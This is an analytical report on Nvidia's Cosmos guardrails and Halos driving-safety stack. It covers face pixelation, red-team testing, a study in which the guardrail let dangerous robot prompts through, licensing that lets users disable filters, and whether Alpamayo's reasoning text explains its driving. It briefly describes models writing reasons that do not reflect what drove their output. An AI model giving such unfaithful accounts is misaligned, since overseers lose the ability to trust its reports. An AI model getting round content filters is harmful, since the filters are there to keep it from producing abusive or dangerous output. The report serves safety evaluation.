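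Nvidia doesn't explain the 20-pixel limit, but detectors tend to make many mistakes on tiny faces. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation* (2026) describes a tool with a limit of 8 pixels. When the researchers removed the limit, the tool found a few more faces but produced about five times as many false detections. They also tested EgoBlur, an existing anonymization tool, and found that it missed many objects at its default confidence threshold of 0.9. Nvidia's high confidence requirement probably makes its filter miss faces too.

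Longer clips make the face filter more likely to fail, because it has to find a face in every frame, whereas the video filter needs to catch only one harmful frame. If RetinaFace detected a given face in each frame 99% of the time, with independent errors, the filter would blur that face throughout only 15% of 189-frame clips. Again, the similarity between frames makes the real figure better. But a single unblurred frame is enough to identify a person, since a viewer can pause the video.

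### Whose privacy?

Faces are usually blurred to protect privacy, and creators of driving datasets do it to comply with laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. This reason applies less to Cosmos because most of the people in its videos don't exist. In explaining the filter, Nvidia cites the needs of robotics and self-driving cars and the reduction of bias, but doesn't mention privacy.

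Real people can still appear in the generated video in two ways. A video model might reproduce a face from its training data, and Nvidia lists 340 million samples of YouTube video among the data for Cosmos 3. More obviously, a developer can give Cosmos 3 a photograph of a real street and have it generate what happens next, including the passers-by in the photograph.

A face filter could do the most for privacy in this second case, but Nvidia's statements about it conflict. In the code repository, Nvidia says the guardrails "blur faces in generated output" and mentions no exception. On the model page, Nvidia tells users to secure the rights to any people in their input, because the generated video "will not blur" them. This warning may just be meant to leave the responsibility with the user. A developer working with real street footage should check the result before sharing it.

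A person can still be identified even when their face is perfectly pixelated. In *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, a study from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023) point out that people are recognizable from their gait, clothes, ears and body shape. They add that ordinary blurring is often too weak to hide the face itself.

Cosmos also doesn't blur number plates, although this is routine for real traffic footage. The driving datasets nuScenes and A2D2 both have blurred plates. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), which covers traffic in India, uses a separate detector for plates and enlarges each face region by 20% before blurring it. For *R-LiViT*, a dataset from three German intersections, Mirlach, Wan and colleagues (2025) searched the pictures by hand and blurred 5,122 faces, plates and other revealing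 details, including advertisements. Cosmos would need to blur a legible plate carried over from a user's photograph, but not one it invented.

### Does blurring reduce bias?

On the page for its Cosmos 3 reasoning model, Nvidia says that blurring all generated faces reduces "potential biases based on age, gender, race and ethnicity". The claim has some merit. If a model tends to give warehouse workers one skin color and managers another, a system trained on the footage is less likely to learn that pattern when the faces are blurred.

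Pixelating a face leaves hands, hair, clothes, height and posture visible, so a child is still obviously a child. Pixelation also keeps the average color of each block, so skin tone may well remain visible.

For a self-driving car, the more serious bias is in which people appear in the generated video. If few of the pedestrians use wheelchairs or wear saris, a detector trained on the footage may be worse at finding such people on the road. Pixelating faces doesn't correct this, and it can make the bias harder to find because it hides facial features that a developer could use to count how often different groups appear.

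The face detector could also introduce bias if it misses some groups' faces more often than others'. The Urban Vision Hackathon team corrected the white balance, contrast and brightness of its pictures before detection, partly to find faces across a range of skin tones. Nvidia's page for the Cosmos guardrail lists "None" under measures taken against unwanted bias.

### What anonymized footage does to a vision model

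Developers who train other systems on Cosmos footage need to know whether pixelated faces make those systems perform worse. The available studies used real photographs rather than generated video, but the question is much the same.

Hukkelås and Lindseth altered the people in three public datasets by blurring faces, covering them with gray boxes or replacing them with synthetic ones. They trained standard vision models on the altered pictures and tested them on unaltered ones, repeating each training run three times to even out chance differences. Two of the datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100K, consist of driving scenes. The third, COCO, contains everyday photographs in which people are often close to the camera and facing it.

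The scores in the table are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. It rises when a model finds more of the people, locates them more accurately and has fewer false alarms. Keypoints are body landmarks such as eyes, elbows and knees.

| Dataset and task | People with a detected face | Original faces | Blurred | Gray box | Synthetic face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, outlining people | 25% | 35.0 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 35.0 |
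| BDD100K, outlining people | 7% | 32.0 | 31.7 | 31.4 | 31.6 |
| COCO, boxes around people | 64% | 55.7 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 54.3 |
| COCO, finding keypoints | 64% | 65.2 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 60.6 |

On the driving scenes, the differences are too small to matter. Much of the reason is that the face detector found a face on only 687 of the 9,954 people in BDD100K (second column), so 93% of them went into the training unchanged. The result shows that altering a few small faces does little harm when training a pedestrian detector, but it is much weaker evidence about footage in which every person stands two meters away with a pixelated face.

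COCO is closer to that situation, and there blurring lowered the keypoint score by 11.7 points. Some of that drop is unsurprising, since the landmarks the model has to find include the eyes, ears and nose. But the score for drawing a box around each person also fell, by 5.4 points. A model trained mostly on people with blurred faces is apparently worse at finding people with normal ones.

Cosmos pixelates faces, a method Hukkelås and Lindseth didn't test. *DeepPrivacy2* (2022), the paper behind their synthetic faces, tested it and reports that pixelation greatly affects training for keypoints. Replacing people with synthetic ones worked much better.

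Mirlach and colleagues found that anonymizing their German pictures had no effect on common object detectors trained on them. Their camera stood 4.5 meters above the ground, and most people were far away. They labeled almost nine people per picture in 2,400 pictures, about 21,000 in all, so the 5,122 blurred regions can have affected at most a quarter of them. The result supports the finding for driving scenes but doesn't show whether it holds at close range.

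Other results are less consistent. *Evaluating the Impact of Data Anonymization on Image Retrieval* (2026) reviews an experiment on Cityscapes in which a model assigned every pixel to a category such as road or person. Blurring reduced performance, but less than cropping people out did. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that blurring improved a model's performance on a similar task. Blurring is unlikely to make training pictures more informative, so differences of a point or two in these experiments probably deserve little weight, unlike the large losses on COCO.

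The studies support Nvidia's decision to leave bodies unblurred. When Hukkelås and Lindseth trained models on footage with the whole person blurred, the models' score for outlining people fell from 35.0 to 2.1 on Cityscapes and from 32.0 to 0.5 on BDD100K.

### Robots that need to see where people look

A robot has to judge whether people are paying attention as well as detect them. A driver approaching a crosswalk checks whether the pedestrian at the curb has noticed the car, and a robot handing someone a heavy box should let go only when the person is paying attention. Both judgments depend partly on the eyes, which pixelation removes. The outline of the head and the hair may still show which way the head is facing, but that is only a rough guide to where someone is looking, since people often glance sideways without turning their heads.

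None of these experiments measured how training on anonymized data affects gaze recognition. The closest evidence is the drop in performance on COCO's keypoints, because a system has to locate the eyes to tell where they point. Hukkelås and Lindseth also cite earlier work in which obscuring faces significantly reduced a model's ability to recognize what people were doing.

The 20-pixel limit makes this worse because the filter pixelates the larger faces, the only ones that could show a robot where a person is looking. It leaves a face 15 pixels wide unchanged, but each eye in that face covers only about three pixels, too few to show gaze. A robot trained mainly on such clips would also not see a clear face at close range until it started working among people. Mixing in real footage with visible faces would help, but the developer would then have to collect the data that Cosmos was supposed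 to replace and get consent from everyone in it.

Researchers who want to protect privacy without spoiling the data recommend replacing real faces with synthetic ones. Cosmos already generates synthetic faces, but post-Guard then pixelates them. This is a reasonable precaution when a face comes from a user's photograph, but pixelating invented faces removes information about gaze and expression and protects hardly anyone, except when the model has reproduced a real face from its training data. If Nvidia could show that such reproductions are rare, a filter that pixelated only the faces carried over from a user's input would suit robot developers better.

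## How the Cosmos guardrails were tested and what holds them in place after release

Nvidia tested the Cosmos filters with a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. The team ran prompts from an internal collection of attacks, and specially trained annotators reviewed the resulting videos. By January 2025, they had examined more than 10,000 distinct prompt-video pairs, according to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*.

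### What the red team recorded

The annotators rated each video from 1 to 5 in several categories of harm based on the policy behind the prompt filter. Unlike a verdict of safe or unsafe, this scale can distinguish a scraped knee from a severed hand. But Nvidia doesn't define the five levels or say which rating counts as a failure.

The annotators also marked the frames where the unsafe content starts and ends, which is useful because post-Guard judges each frame separately. If blood is visible from frame 80 to frame 95 of a 121-frame clip, the classifier should flag those 16 frames and not the other 105. With enough annotated clips, Nvidia can calculate how often the classifier misses harmful frames and how often it flags harmless ones.

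The red team also tested each filter on its own. Testing the whole chain can hide weaknesses in later filters. If a prompt contains a forbidden word, the chain blocks it before any video is made, so the video classifier is never tested on it. Users who start from a picture depend much more on that classifier, since pre-Guard checks only text.

It isn't clear how the red team obtained its videos. Each of the 10,000 prompts has a video, but a blocked prompt produces none, so either the testers ran the generator without the prompt filters or the filters let all of these prompts through. The first seems more likely, because Nvidia used datasets from the red team to evaluate the video filter, which requires many harmful videos. In that case, the 10,000 pairs are mostly test material, and the number doesn't indicate how many attacks the complete guardrail stopped.

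### Four kinds of test

Nvidia divides its safety tests into four categories. In one of them, targeted unsafe testing, testers write requests that a user with little technical knowledge might type. Nvidia expects the prompt filters to catch most of these.

Adversarial testing imitates attacks from published research. It also uses automated tools such as Garak, a program that tries known attacks on language models, and prompts from safety datasets such as Aegis. The Aegis prompts are a doubtful choice because Nvidia trained its first prompt classifier on that dataset. Unless the testers used only examples held out of training, some of the test prompts and their labels were already in the classifier's training data.

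The third category is upsampler toxicity, the harmful detail that the prompt upsampler can add to an innocent request. Results from the original upsampler may not apply to Cosmos 3, which lets developers choose the language model that expands their prompts. Nvidia's example on the model page uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

In accidental mishap testing, testers enter a harmless prompt and check whether the video is harmful anyway. Nvidia calls this the hardest category to test because no fixed method exists. Almost any prompt might go wrong, and the same prompt gives a different video each time. This category also matters most to ordinary Cosmos users, who make harmless requests such as footage of forklifts. Nvidia could get a fair estimate of how often these requests produce harmful videos by having annotators review a random sample from its hosted service.

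All four categories cover harmful content that gets through. They don't measure how often the guardrail blocks a legitimate request, such as one for footage of a crash with injured people, though a developer of self-driving cars would notice this error first.

### The missing error rates

Nvidia gives no error rate for the guardrail in the Cosmos paper or on its later model pages. The page for the Cosmos 3 reasoning model repeats the figure of 10,000 pairs from January 2025, when Cosmos had a different prompt classifier and could not generate sound or robot movements. Nvidia mentions red-team tests of video, reasoning, sound and actions on the main Cosmos 3 page but gives no results.

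Even if testers try n prompts and see no failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Suppose a quarter of the 10,000 pairs were accidental mishap tests and every video was harmless. The failure rate could still be as high as 3/2,500, or 0.12%, and a developer who generates 100,000 training clips could end up with 120 harmful ones. This calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the developer's own, which prompts written by a red team probably don't.

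The only outside test was brief, and its results were unfavorable. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) studies how an attacker could use a world model to corrupt the data robots learn from. The researchers switched on the guardrail of Cosmos Predict 2.5 and asked for videos of a robot doing dangerous things. The guardrail let through prompts such as "pick up the handgun" and also failed to stop the researchers' attacks. They call it insufficient for preventing harmful demonstrations, meaning videos that could teach a robot a harmful task.

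The researchers describe these results as preliminary and don't report how many prompts they tried. The handgun prompt is also a debatable failure. Weapons are on Nvidia's list of forbidden categories, but a police robot that clears evidence from a room has to pick up handguns, and the video need not show anything gory or indecent. The more serious problem is that the guardrail checks whether a video is fit for people to watch, while the harm here comes from a robot learning to copy it. The researchers suggest a different check, one that would flag videos that don't match their prompts.

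### From built in to optional

In its documentation for the first Cosmos models, Nvidia stated that the guardrail "cannot be disabled" in the software that generates the videos. This could only apply to the software as Nvidia supplied it, since the code is public and developers can change it. Nvidia makes a weaker claim for Cosmos 3, describing the guardrail as "enabled by default" on its reference page from August 2026. The guardrail is a setting in the Cosmos 3 software.

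The filters are separate programs, and the video model works the same way without them. Nvidia's filter code is available as a separate package, which developers have to install for some ways of running Cosmos 3.

One safeguard, the selection of training data, stays with the model after it is downloaded. Nvidia compared the data for Cosmos 3 with databases of known child abuse images and of intimate images shared without consent. It also used classifiers to find other explicit or violent material, and had people review selected datasets. A model trained on little of this material should be worse at generating it, even if a user disables the filters. But Nvidia concedes that this screening of training data is never complete, and a user can train the model further on other footage.

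### The license

Nvidia has also relied on its license to keep the guardrail in place. Under the April 2025 license (Nvidia, 2025), users who bypassed, disabled or weakened a guardrail automatically lost their rights to the model. That October, Nvidia (2025) added an exception for users who replace the guardrail with a "substantially similar" one that suits their use. This was sensible because a company that needs footage of injured pedestrians could now replace a filter that rejects such footage with one that still blocks sexual content.

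Cosmos 3 has a different license, OpenMDW-1.1. The Linux Foundation developed it for AI models, and Nvidia planned to adopt it for future Cosmos releases, according to Enterprise AI World's *The Linux Foundation Releases OpenMDW 1.1*. SPDX's *OpenMDW License Agreement v1.0* permits use "without restriction". The only substantive change in version 1.1 was to the clause about lawsuits, according to *For Approval*, the request for Open Source Initiative approval of the license. Users lose their rights if they sue over patents or copyright, and anyone who passes the model on has to include the license text and notices, but neither condition concerns guardrails.

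| License | Where it applies | What happens if a user disables the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Open Model License, April 2025 | Earlier Cosmos models released under this version | The user's rights end |
| Nvidia Open Model License, October 2025 | Cosmos Predict 2.5, among others | The user's rights end unless a similar guardrail replaces it |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | Cosmos 3 | The license has no penalty |

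Nvidia's page for the Cosmos 3 reasoning model still contains the old warning that bypassing the guardrail ends the user's rights. This is almost certainly leftover text, since the main model page and the August reference page both list OpenMDW-1.1 as the license.

Nvidia's *Cosmos Guardrail1* shows that the guardrail package has its own license, which still contains the strict clause. Read literally, the clause takes away a user's right to use the guardrail if they disable it, which is a weak deterrent.

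The old clause was never a strong barrier either. Nvidia had to find out about a violation before it could act, and license terms are unlikely to deter someone who wants to make abusive videos. The clause probably had more effect on companies, whose lawyers read licenses and might have told engineers to leave the filters on. With Cosmos 3, Nvidia has given up that influence in exchange for a simpler, more open license.

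### Hosted and downloaded models

Nvidia has much more control when people use Cosmos on its own servers. For this hosted service, Nvidia says it verifies users' identities and accounts, records their activity and flags suspicious patterns, limits how many requests they can make, and has a moderation team that reviews questionable videos and can ban users. The filters check each prompt separately, but monitoring can reveal that someone has tried 500 variations of a forbidden one.

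None of this applies to a downloaded model. Nvidia acknowledges that it then has "less visibility into how or where Cosmos is deployed" and fewer opportunities to enforce its rules. It may well have no visibility into a model running on a company's private computers. Nvidia makes users responsible for preventing misuse.

Downloading also appears to be the normal way to use Cosmos for serious work. Hugging Face, the site where Nvidia publishes the models, counted 220,518 downloads of the 16-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 model in one month of 2026, though one user can download it many times. Nvidia describes the hosted versions as a way to try a model before downloading it. In August it offered five hosted versions, two of them from Cosmos 3, and had scheduled one of the others, Transfer 2.5, to close in mid-November.

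Nvidia has good reasons to allow downloads. A carmaker may not want to send it unreleased footage, and a robotics company often has to train the model on its own machine. Nvidia says open models also help developers who can't afford paid services. But the strongest measures against misuse apply to Nvidia's hosted service, which matters less than downloads for this kind of work.

Some developers use Cosmos through other cloud providers, such as Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave. These providers can also monitor their customers, but each decides whether to check video requests as Nvidia does.

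### Who has to mark generated video

A watermark is a signal in a video that software can detect but viewers usually don't notice. Platforms and journalists can use it to recognize a clip as AI-generated. Nvidia calls watermarks crucial for tracing such videos, but it generally leaves watermarking to users and encourages them to find open-source tools. Watermarks aren't on its list of measures for the hosted service.

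Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine for most companies at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

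The law applies to AI systems, and a model alone is not a system. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt open-source models and tools that aren't systems, though the Commission encourages their developers to build in marking anyway. A complete system must comply even if it is open source.

Nvidia's hosted video generator looks like a system, because a user can enter a prompt and get a video. Nvidia therefore has to mark the videos if it offers the generator in the EU. A company that builds its own video service on a downloaded Cosmos model becomes the provider of that service and has to mark the videos itself. The download is harder to classify, since it comes with code for running the model and a set of filters. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

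According to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, a provider may use marking built in by the model's developer but remains responsible for showing that the output complies. The EU's voluntary code of practice from June 2026 takes the same approach. It also calls for marks that survive cropping, recompression and deliberate attempts at removal, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). Because Nvidia leaves watermarking to users, a company that builds on Cosmos should plan to add its own.

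Much Cosmos footage will never need a mark. The guidelines exclude output that stays inside an organization behind safeguards such as access controls, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. This exception should cover a robot maker that generates clips and trains on them internally, but it no longer applies if the company publishes the clips as a dataset. If the company publishes a deepfake, such as a realistic clip of a real person doing something that never happened, it also has to tell viewers the clip is artificial.

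### A new legal reason to keep the filters

A second EU rule concerns the filters more directly. Since December 2, 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026), the AI Act has banned systems made to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers general systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack adequate safeguards.

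The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists prompt guardrails, content classifiers and data cleaning as possible safeguards, and Cosmos has all three. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also account for foreseeable ways to bypass them without significant technical modification.

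This gives the provider of a Cosmos service a reason to measure error rates, because without them it is hard to show that a filter works. It also makes an optional filter a weak defense on its own, since changing a setting is hardly a significant modification. For correcting misuse that someone has observed or reported, the law does consider how a system reaches its users, including through open-source release. How much regulators will expect from the developer of an open model is still uncertain.

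### Which models the filters cover

Nvidia designed the guardrail for models that generate video, and its reference page describes it in terms of generation. The Cosmos 3 reasoning model takes in text, pictures or video but outputs only text. The model's page still contains the old guardrail text, including the blurring of generated faces, so that text is poor evidence that any of the filters apply to this model.

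In Nvidia's sample code, the examples that generate video or robot actions turn the guardrail on. The example for the reasoning model, which plans how a robot should put a flower into a red bottle, has no such option. A text plan can also be dangerous, for instance if it has a household robot leave a pan of oil on a hot stove to fetch the laundry. Nvidia documents no filter that would check such a plan.

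### Nothing checks the robot's movements

The gap matters more for actions. Nvidia reports that Cosmos 3 matches or beats specialized models in tests of robot control and related tasks. The model outputs an action as a list of numbers for each frame, ten for a single robot arm and 29 for a humanoid. These numbers can describe the position of a joint or how far a gripper is open.

None of the guardrail's four filters examines these numbers. For example, the prompt "Hand the cup to the customer" is harmless, but if the resulting movement drives the gripper into the customer's face, the numbers still go to the robot unchecked. When the model also generates a video of the movement, the video classifier might flag visible blood, but Nvidia didn't design it to recognize a collision.

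According to its safety information for Cosmos 3, Nvidia removed unsafe control sequences and physically implausible movements from the training data. This should make dangerous movements less common, but it doesn't stop one when it occurs. Nvidia also states there that Cosmos 3 is not a safety-certified component and that it has not designed or tested the model for uses in which a failure could injure someone. Taken literally, this excludes almost any robot that works near people and is strong enough to be useful. The statement is partly a legal disclaimer, but it is also a fair description of what the guardrail doesn't cover.

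A fifth filter, for actions, would solve only part of the problem. It could reject movements that exceed a speed limit or bend a joint too far. But a swing of a robot's arm that is harmless in an empty cage is dangerous when a worker is standing next to it, even though the arm's speed and joint angles are the same. The machine therefore also needs sensors that detect the worker and a safety function that can stop the arm whatever movement the model has proposed.

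## Halos in the car

Halos includes software that can brake the car regardless of the path the driving model has proposed, a safety function that Cosmos lacks. The computer running this software can fail, so Nvidia builds protection into the chip and each layer above it.

### Fault detection in the chip

When it launched Halos, Nvidia said its car chip had "hundreds of built-in safety mechanisms" but didn't describe them. Chips of this kind generally use a few well-known techniques. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each block of data. If a stray particle flips one bit, the chip can use the check bits to find and correct the error. Two processor cores can run the same instructions while a circuit compares their results. A watchdog timer raises an alarm if a program stops sending signals on schedule, as happens when the computer freezes.

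Nvidia also counts more than 22,000 safety monitors across the platform in its overview of Halos. That count doesn't measure the share of faults the monitors catch, which is what ISO 26262 grades. The standard's ASIL D target is to cover at least 99% of the hardware faults that could lead directly to danger, compared with 90% for ASIL B. TÜV SÜD rated the Orin chip at only ASIL B on this measure, so the chip could miss ten times the share of dangerous faults that the ASIL D target allows.

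These mechanisms catch only wrong calculations, not SOTIF failures such as a network mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow.

### Halos OS, layer by layer

In March 2026, Nvidia (2026) introduced Halos OS, which has three layers of software. It runs on DRIVE Hyperion, Nvidia's standard set of computers and sensors for self-driving cars.

The bottom layer, Halos Core, is the next generation of the DriveOS operating system. It includes a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into several virtual ones, each with its own memory and share of processing time. Cars need this separation because Nvidia's newer Thor chip can run both the driving software and the entertainment screens. If a music app crashes, the hypervisor keeps it from overwriting the braking software's data or using up the processor time reserved for braking.

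Nvidia writes that this isolation works "so failures can't reach vehicle controls", which is true of a crashed program but not of every failure. A driving model that misjudges a pedestrian keeps running and sends a correctly formatted path through the proper channel, so the hypervisor lets it through.

Halos Core also has safety-certified support for CUDA and TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running programs and trained networks on its graphics processors. Certified software of this type should carry out a network's calculations correctly, even if the network's output is wrong.

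Halos SDK, the middle layer, connects the driving software to the car. It converts data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a common form, so a carmaker can replace a camera without rewriting all the software that uses its pictures. It also has a single interface to the rest of the vehicle, a framework for handling errors and a data recorder, which could help investigators after a crash. A scheduler keeps the timing of programs predictable, which matters because at 50 km/h, a picture that arrives a tenth of a second late shows a pedestrian 1.4 meters farther away than they are.

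The top layer, Halos Applications, contains rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning and blind spot monitoring. A simple braking rule might calculate the time to collision, which is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it, and brake when that time falls below a limit. Engineers can test such a rule thoroughly because the same inputs always produce the same output.

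The inputs are harder to test. They come from perception software that maintains a "world model", here meaning an estimate of what currently surrounds the car, not a video generator like Cosmos. Nvidia's safety report describes driving software that combines traditional signal processing with more than 20 neural networks. A completely predictable braking rule can therefore depend on a distance estimated by a neural network.

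### When each guardrail works

Nvidia also sorts the parts of Halos into design-time, validation-time and deployment-time guardrails. Design-time guardrails include the safety mechanisms in the chip, a disciplined development process and the removal of undesirable driving behavior from the training data. Validation-time guardrails are the simulations and tests that engineers use to look for dangerous behavior, some of which run in scenes from Cosmos. Deployment-time guardrails work in the moving car and include the hypervisor, the error handling and the rule-based functions.

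One component can belong to more than one stage, since engineers design an emergency brake, test it and then install it in a car. The classification still helps in judging safety claims. Clean training data makes the car less likely to choose a bad path, and simulation may reveal the problem before the car goes on sale, but only deployment-time measures can help once the car is heading for a pedestrian.

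### Alpamayo and the conventional stack

Alpamayo is Nvidia's family of open driving models. Version 1.5, announced in March 2026, takes in video, the car's recent movements, navigation guidance and written prompts. It outputs a path for the car and a reasoning trace, which is a written account of why the path makes sense. Nvidia says more than 100,000 automotive developers had downloaded Alpamayo by then.

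Briski describes Alpamayo 2 Edge, a Cosmos-based model presented in October, as a compact model for planning directly in the car on the Thor chip. It has 2 billion parameters and runs at a planned rate of 10 Hz, according to 凤凰网. On December 1, Nvidia presented the same model for industrial vehicles, humanoids and four-legged robots. Because a function like lane departure warning is no use in a quarry, developers of those machines will need different rule-based functions around the model.

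Nvidia's DRIVE AV software, which the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses, runs a learned, end-to-end driving model in parallel with what Nvidia calls a classical safety stack. Nvidia calls this a "dual-stack architecture", where a stack is the whole chain of software from the sensors to the controls.

A diagram in Nvidia's Halos overview shows sensor data and navigation instructions feeding both an end-to-end model and a modular stack, which has separate stages for perception, prediction and planning. Safety guardrails and a check for anomalies and uncertainty sit between these two systems and the car's controls. The controls receive either a validated version of the end-to-end plan or a fallback plan.

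The diagram leaves out the rule for choosing between the two plans, and much of the system's safety depends on that rule. A guardrail could reject any path that comes within a certain distance of a person, keep the model's path but lower the speed, or compare both plans and choose the more cautious one. These designs would behave differently on the same street, and an outside engineer can't assess the system without knowing which one Nvidia uses.

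### A pedestrian in the planned path

Suppose a car with this architecture drives past a row of parked vehicles at 50 km/h, or 13.9 meters per second. A woman 25 meters ahead starts to cross the road at 1.5 meters per second. She is 2 meters from the car's path, which is 1.9 meters wide. The end-to-end model outputs a trajectory that keeps the car at the same speed, perhaps because most pedestrians in its training footage waited for the car to pass.

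To detect the conflict, the modular stack has to find her in the sensor data, estimate her speed and direction, and compare her future positions with the car's. The car would reach her crossing point after 25 / 13.9 = 1.8 seconds. By then she would have walked 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7 meters and would be 0.7 meters inside the car's path, so the guardrail should reject the plan.

The fallback plan then takes over. The modular stack needs to have it ready, because planning from scratch would waste time. In this street the best fallback is probably to brake hard in the lane, since swerving could take the car into oncoming traffic. If the brakes slow the car by 8 m/s², a reasonable figure for a dry road, it needs 13.9² / (2 × 8) = 12 meters to stop. What happens to the woman depends on how much time passes between her first step and the braking:

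| Delay before the car brakes | Distance covered during the delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 6.9 meters | The car stops 6 meters short of her |
| 1.0 second | 13.9 meters | The car hits her at 14 km/h |
| 1.5 seconds | 20.8 meters | The car hits her at 40 km/h |

The car can stop in time only if the delay is below about 0.93 seconds, or nine planning cycles of a model that runs at 10 Hz. That delay includes camera exposure, detection, the choice of plan and the build-up of brake pressure. Nvidia's software tracks objects over several frames, which helps reject false detections but uses some of the available time.

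A guardrail that reacted to the first frame would brake sooner, but it would also brake for shadows and for people about to stop at the curb. Sudden, unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision. Engineers therefore have to choose a braking threshold that balances the risk to pedestrians against the risk to the driver behind.

They also need a rule for returning control to the end-to-end model. If the guardrail accepted the model's plan again as soon as the car had slowed a little, the car could repeatedly accelerate toward the woman and brake. One remedy is to keep the fallback plan active until she has left the road.

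A human driver may not be much of a backup here. In a Level 2 car, which steers and brakes under the driver's supervision, the driver has to notice that the car isn't slowing down and then reach for the pedal, which easily takes a second or more. A Level 4 car drives itself within its operational design domain, so its design can't depend on a driver at all.

### If both stacks miss her

If only the modular stack fails to detect the woman, the end-to-end model should still plan a path that avoids her. If both fail, the guardrail compares the proposed path with an apparently empty road and approves it. If the emergency braking rule uses the same perception, it doesn't trigger either, because it has no obstacle to calculate a time to collision for. This is another SOTIF failure, which an ASIL D operating system doesn't prevent.

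How much protection the second stack adds depends on how often the two fail together. The probability that both miss a pedestrian is

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(modular stack misses, given that the model has missed)

Suppose each stack misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. But if the modular stack also failed in a tenth of the cases where the model does, both would miss the same person once in 100,000 encounters, a thousand times as often. Engineers can't see this difference in either stack's average score, so they have to count how many of the model's failures the modular stack shares.

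The two stacks are likely to share some failures. Both may use the same cameras, so low sun or a dirty lens affects both. Both contain neural networks, which may have the same gaps in their training footage. They may also receive their data through the same sensor interface in Halos SDK, where one wrong timestamp or calibration value could cause errors in both. Nvidia's safety report lists dependent failure analysis, a search for causes that can disable supposedly independent parts, among its methods. Shared training gaps are harder to find than a shared power supply, which engineers can trace on a circuit diagram, because no comparable diagram shows what two networks failed to learn.

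Adding a different kind of sensor helps more than running a second network on the same camera. Lidar supplies its own light and radar doesn't need any, so either may detect a person in a dark coat whom the cameras miss. Nvidia combines radar, lidar, cameras and ultrasonic sensors for this reason. But the benefit depends on how the software combines their data. If the car brakes only when a camera confirms that a radar reflection is a person, it still won't brake for someone the camera misses, but braking for every unexplained reflection would make it stop for metal signs and drain covers.

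The check for anomalies and uncertainty could catch some shared errors, for instance when fog makes all the detections unreliable. According to Nvidia's safety report, when the car recognizes bad conditions, the system hands control to the driver in sudden heavy rain and comes to a safe stop in serious danger. But neural networks can be confident and wrong, so the system may show no sign of uncertainty when both stacks miss a pedestrian.

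### Does Alpamayo's reasoning explain its driving?

Nvidia presents Alpamayo as a basis for "safe, transparent, reasoning-based" vehicles. In describing Halos Applications, it calls explainability and transparency essential for end-to-end models and cites Alpamayo's chain-of-thought reasoning, which is written out step by step, as an example. An engineer who reads "slowing for the cyclist on the right" learns more than one who sees only a list of coordinates.

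The model generates both the text and the path, and nothing guarantees that the reason in the text determined the path. Language models have this problem too. In a common type of experiment, researchers slip a hint about the answer into a question. The model often follows the hint and then writes a plausible argument that doesn't mention it.

A driving model's reasoning can go wrong in several ways, and each requires a different test. The model's text may contradict its planned path, as when it writes that it is yielding to a pedestrian but keeps its speed. A program can check for this by comparing the stated maneuver with the planned speeds. Developers can also reward the model in training when its text and path agree.

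The reasoning text can match the car's path and still give the wrong reason for it. The car may slow down because the vehicle ahead has its brake lights on, while the text gives a pedestrian on the sidewalk as the reason. To find this out, a developer has to change the scene. If the car brakes just as hard after the developer removes the pedestrian from the video, the pedestrian wasn't the reason. Removing the brake lights should then change the path. Nvidia's simulation tools are well suited to this test because they can alter recorded scenes. A developer can also edit the reasoning text and check whether the path changes with it.

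Finally, the text may accurately report the model's mistaken view of the road. A model that hasn't detected the woman between the parked cars may write that the lane is clear and drive accordingly. Its reasoning matches its driving, but the car still hits her. The text could help somewhat, but only if the modular stack had detected her and the guardrail compared the text with that stack's list of objects.

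Nvidia gives no results from tests like these in its announcement of Alpamayo 1.5, but it says developers can replay scenarios and query the model's decisions. A replay with a changed scene is good evidence of how the model chose its path. The model's answer to a later question is weaker evidence, because it is newly generated text that may not reflect how the model made the choice.

The reasoning traces also contain too much text for anyone to check while driving. A model that plans ten times a second would produce 36,000 sentences an hour if each plan came with one sentence of reasoning. The traces are therefore mainly useful for sorting and investigating failures later. But until experiments show that the stated reasons control the car's path, a safety case shouldn't treat them as evidence of why the car acted as it did.

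### What the assessors approved

Nvidia advertises more than 30 safety and cybersecurity certificates. The table lists the main ones for cars. It also includes Halos Core, though Nvidia doesn't name an assessor for it in its description of Halos OS.

| Assessor | What it assessed | Standard or requirements | Type of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜV SÜD | DriveOS 6.0 | ISO 26262, ASIL D | Component |
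| TÜV SÜD | Orin chip | ISO 26262, ASIL D for systematic faults and ASIL B for random faults | Component |
| TÜV SÜD | Orin board, and the board and chip together | ISO 26262, ASIL D | Design concept |
| TÜV SÜD | Nvidia's core development processes for cars | ISO 26262, ASIL D | Process |
| TÜV SÜD | Engineering processes for car chips, platforms and software | ISO/SAE 21434 (cybersecurity) | Process |
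| TÜV Rheinland | DRIVE AV | United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems | Driving system |
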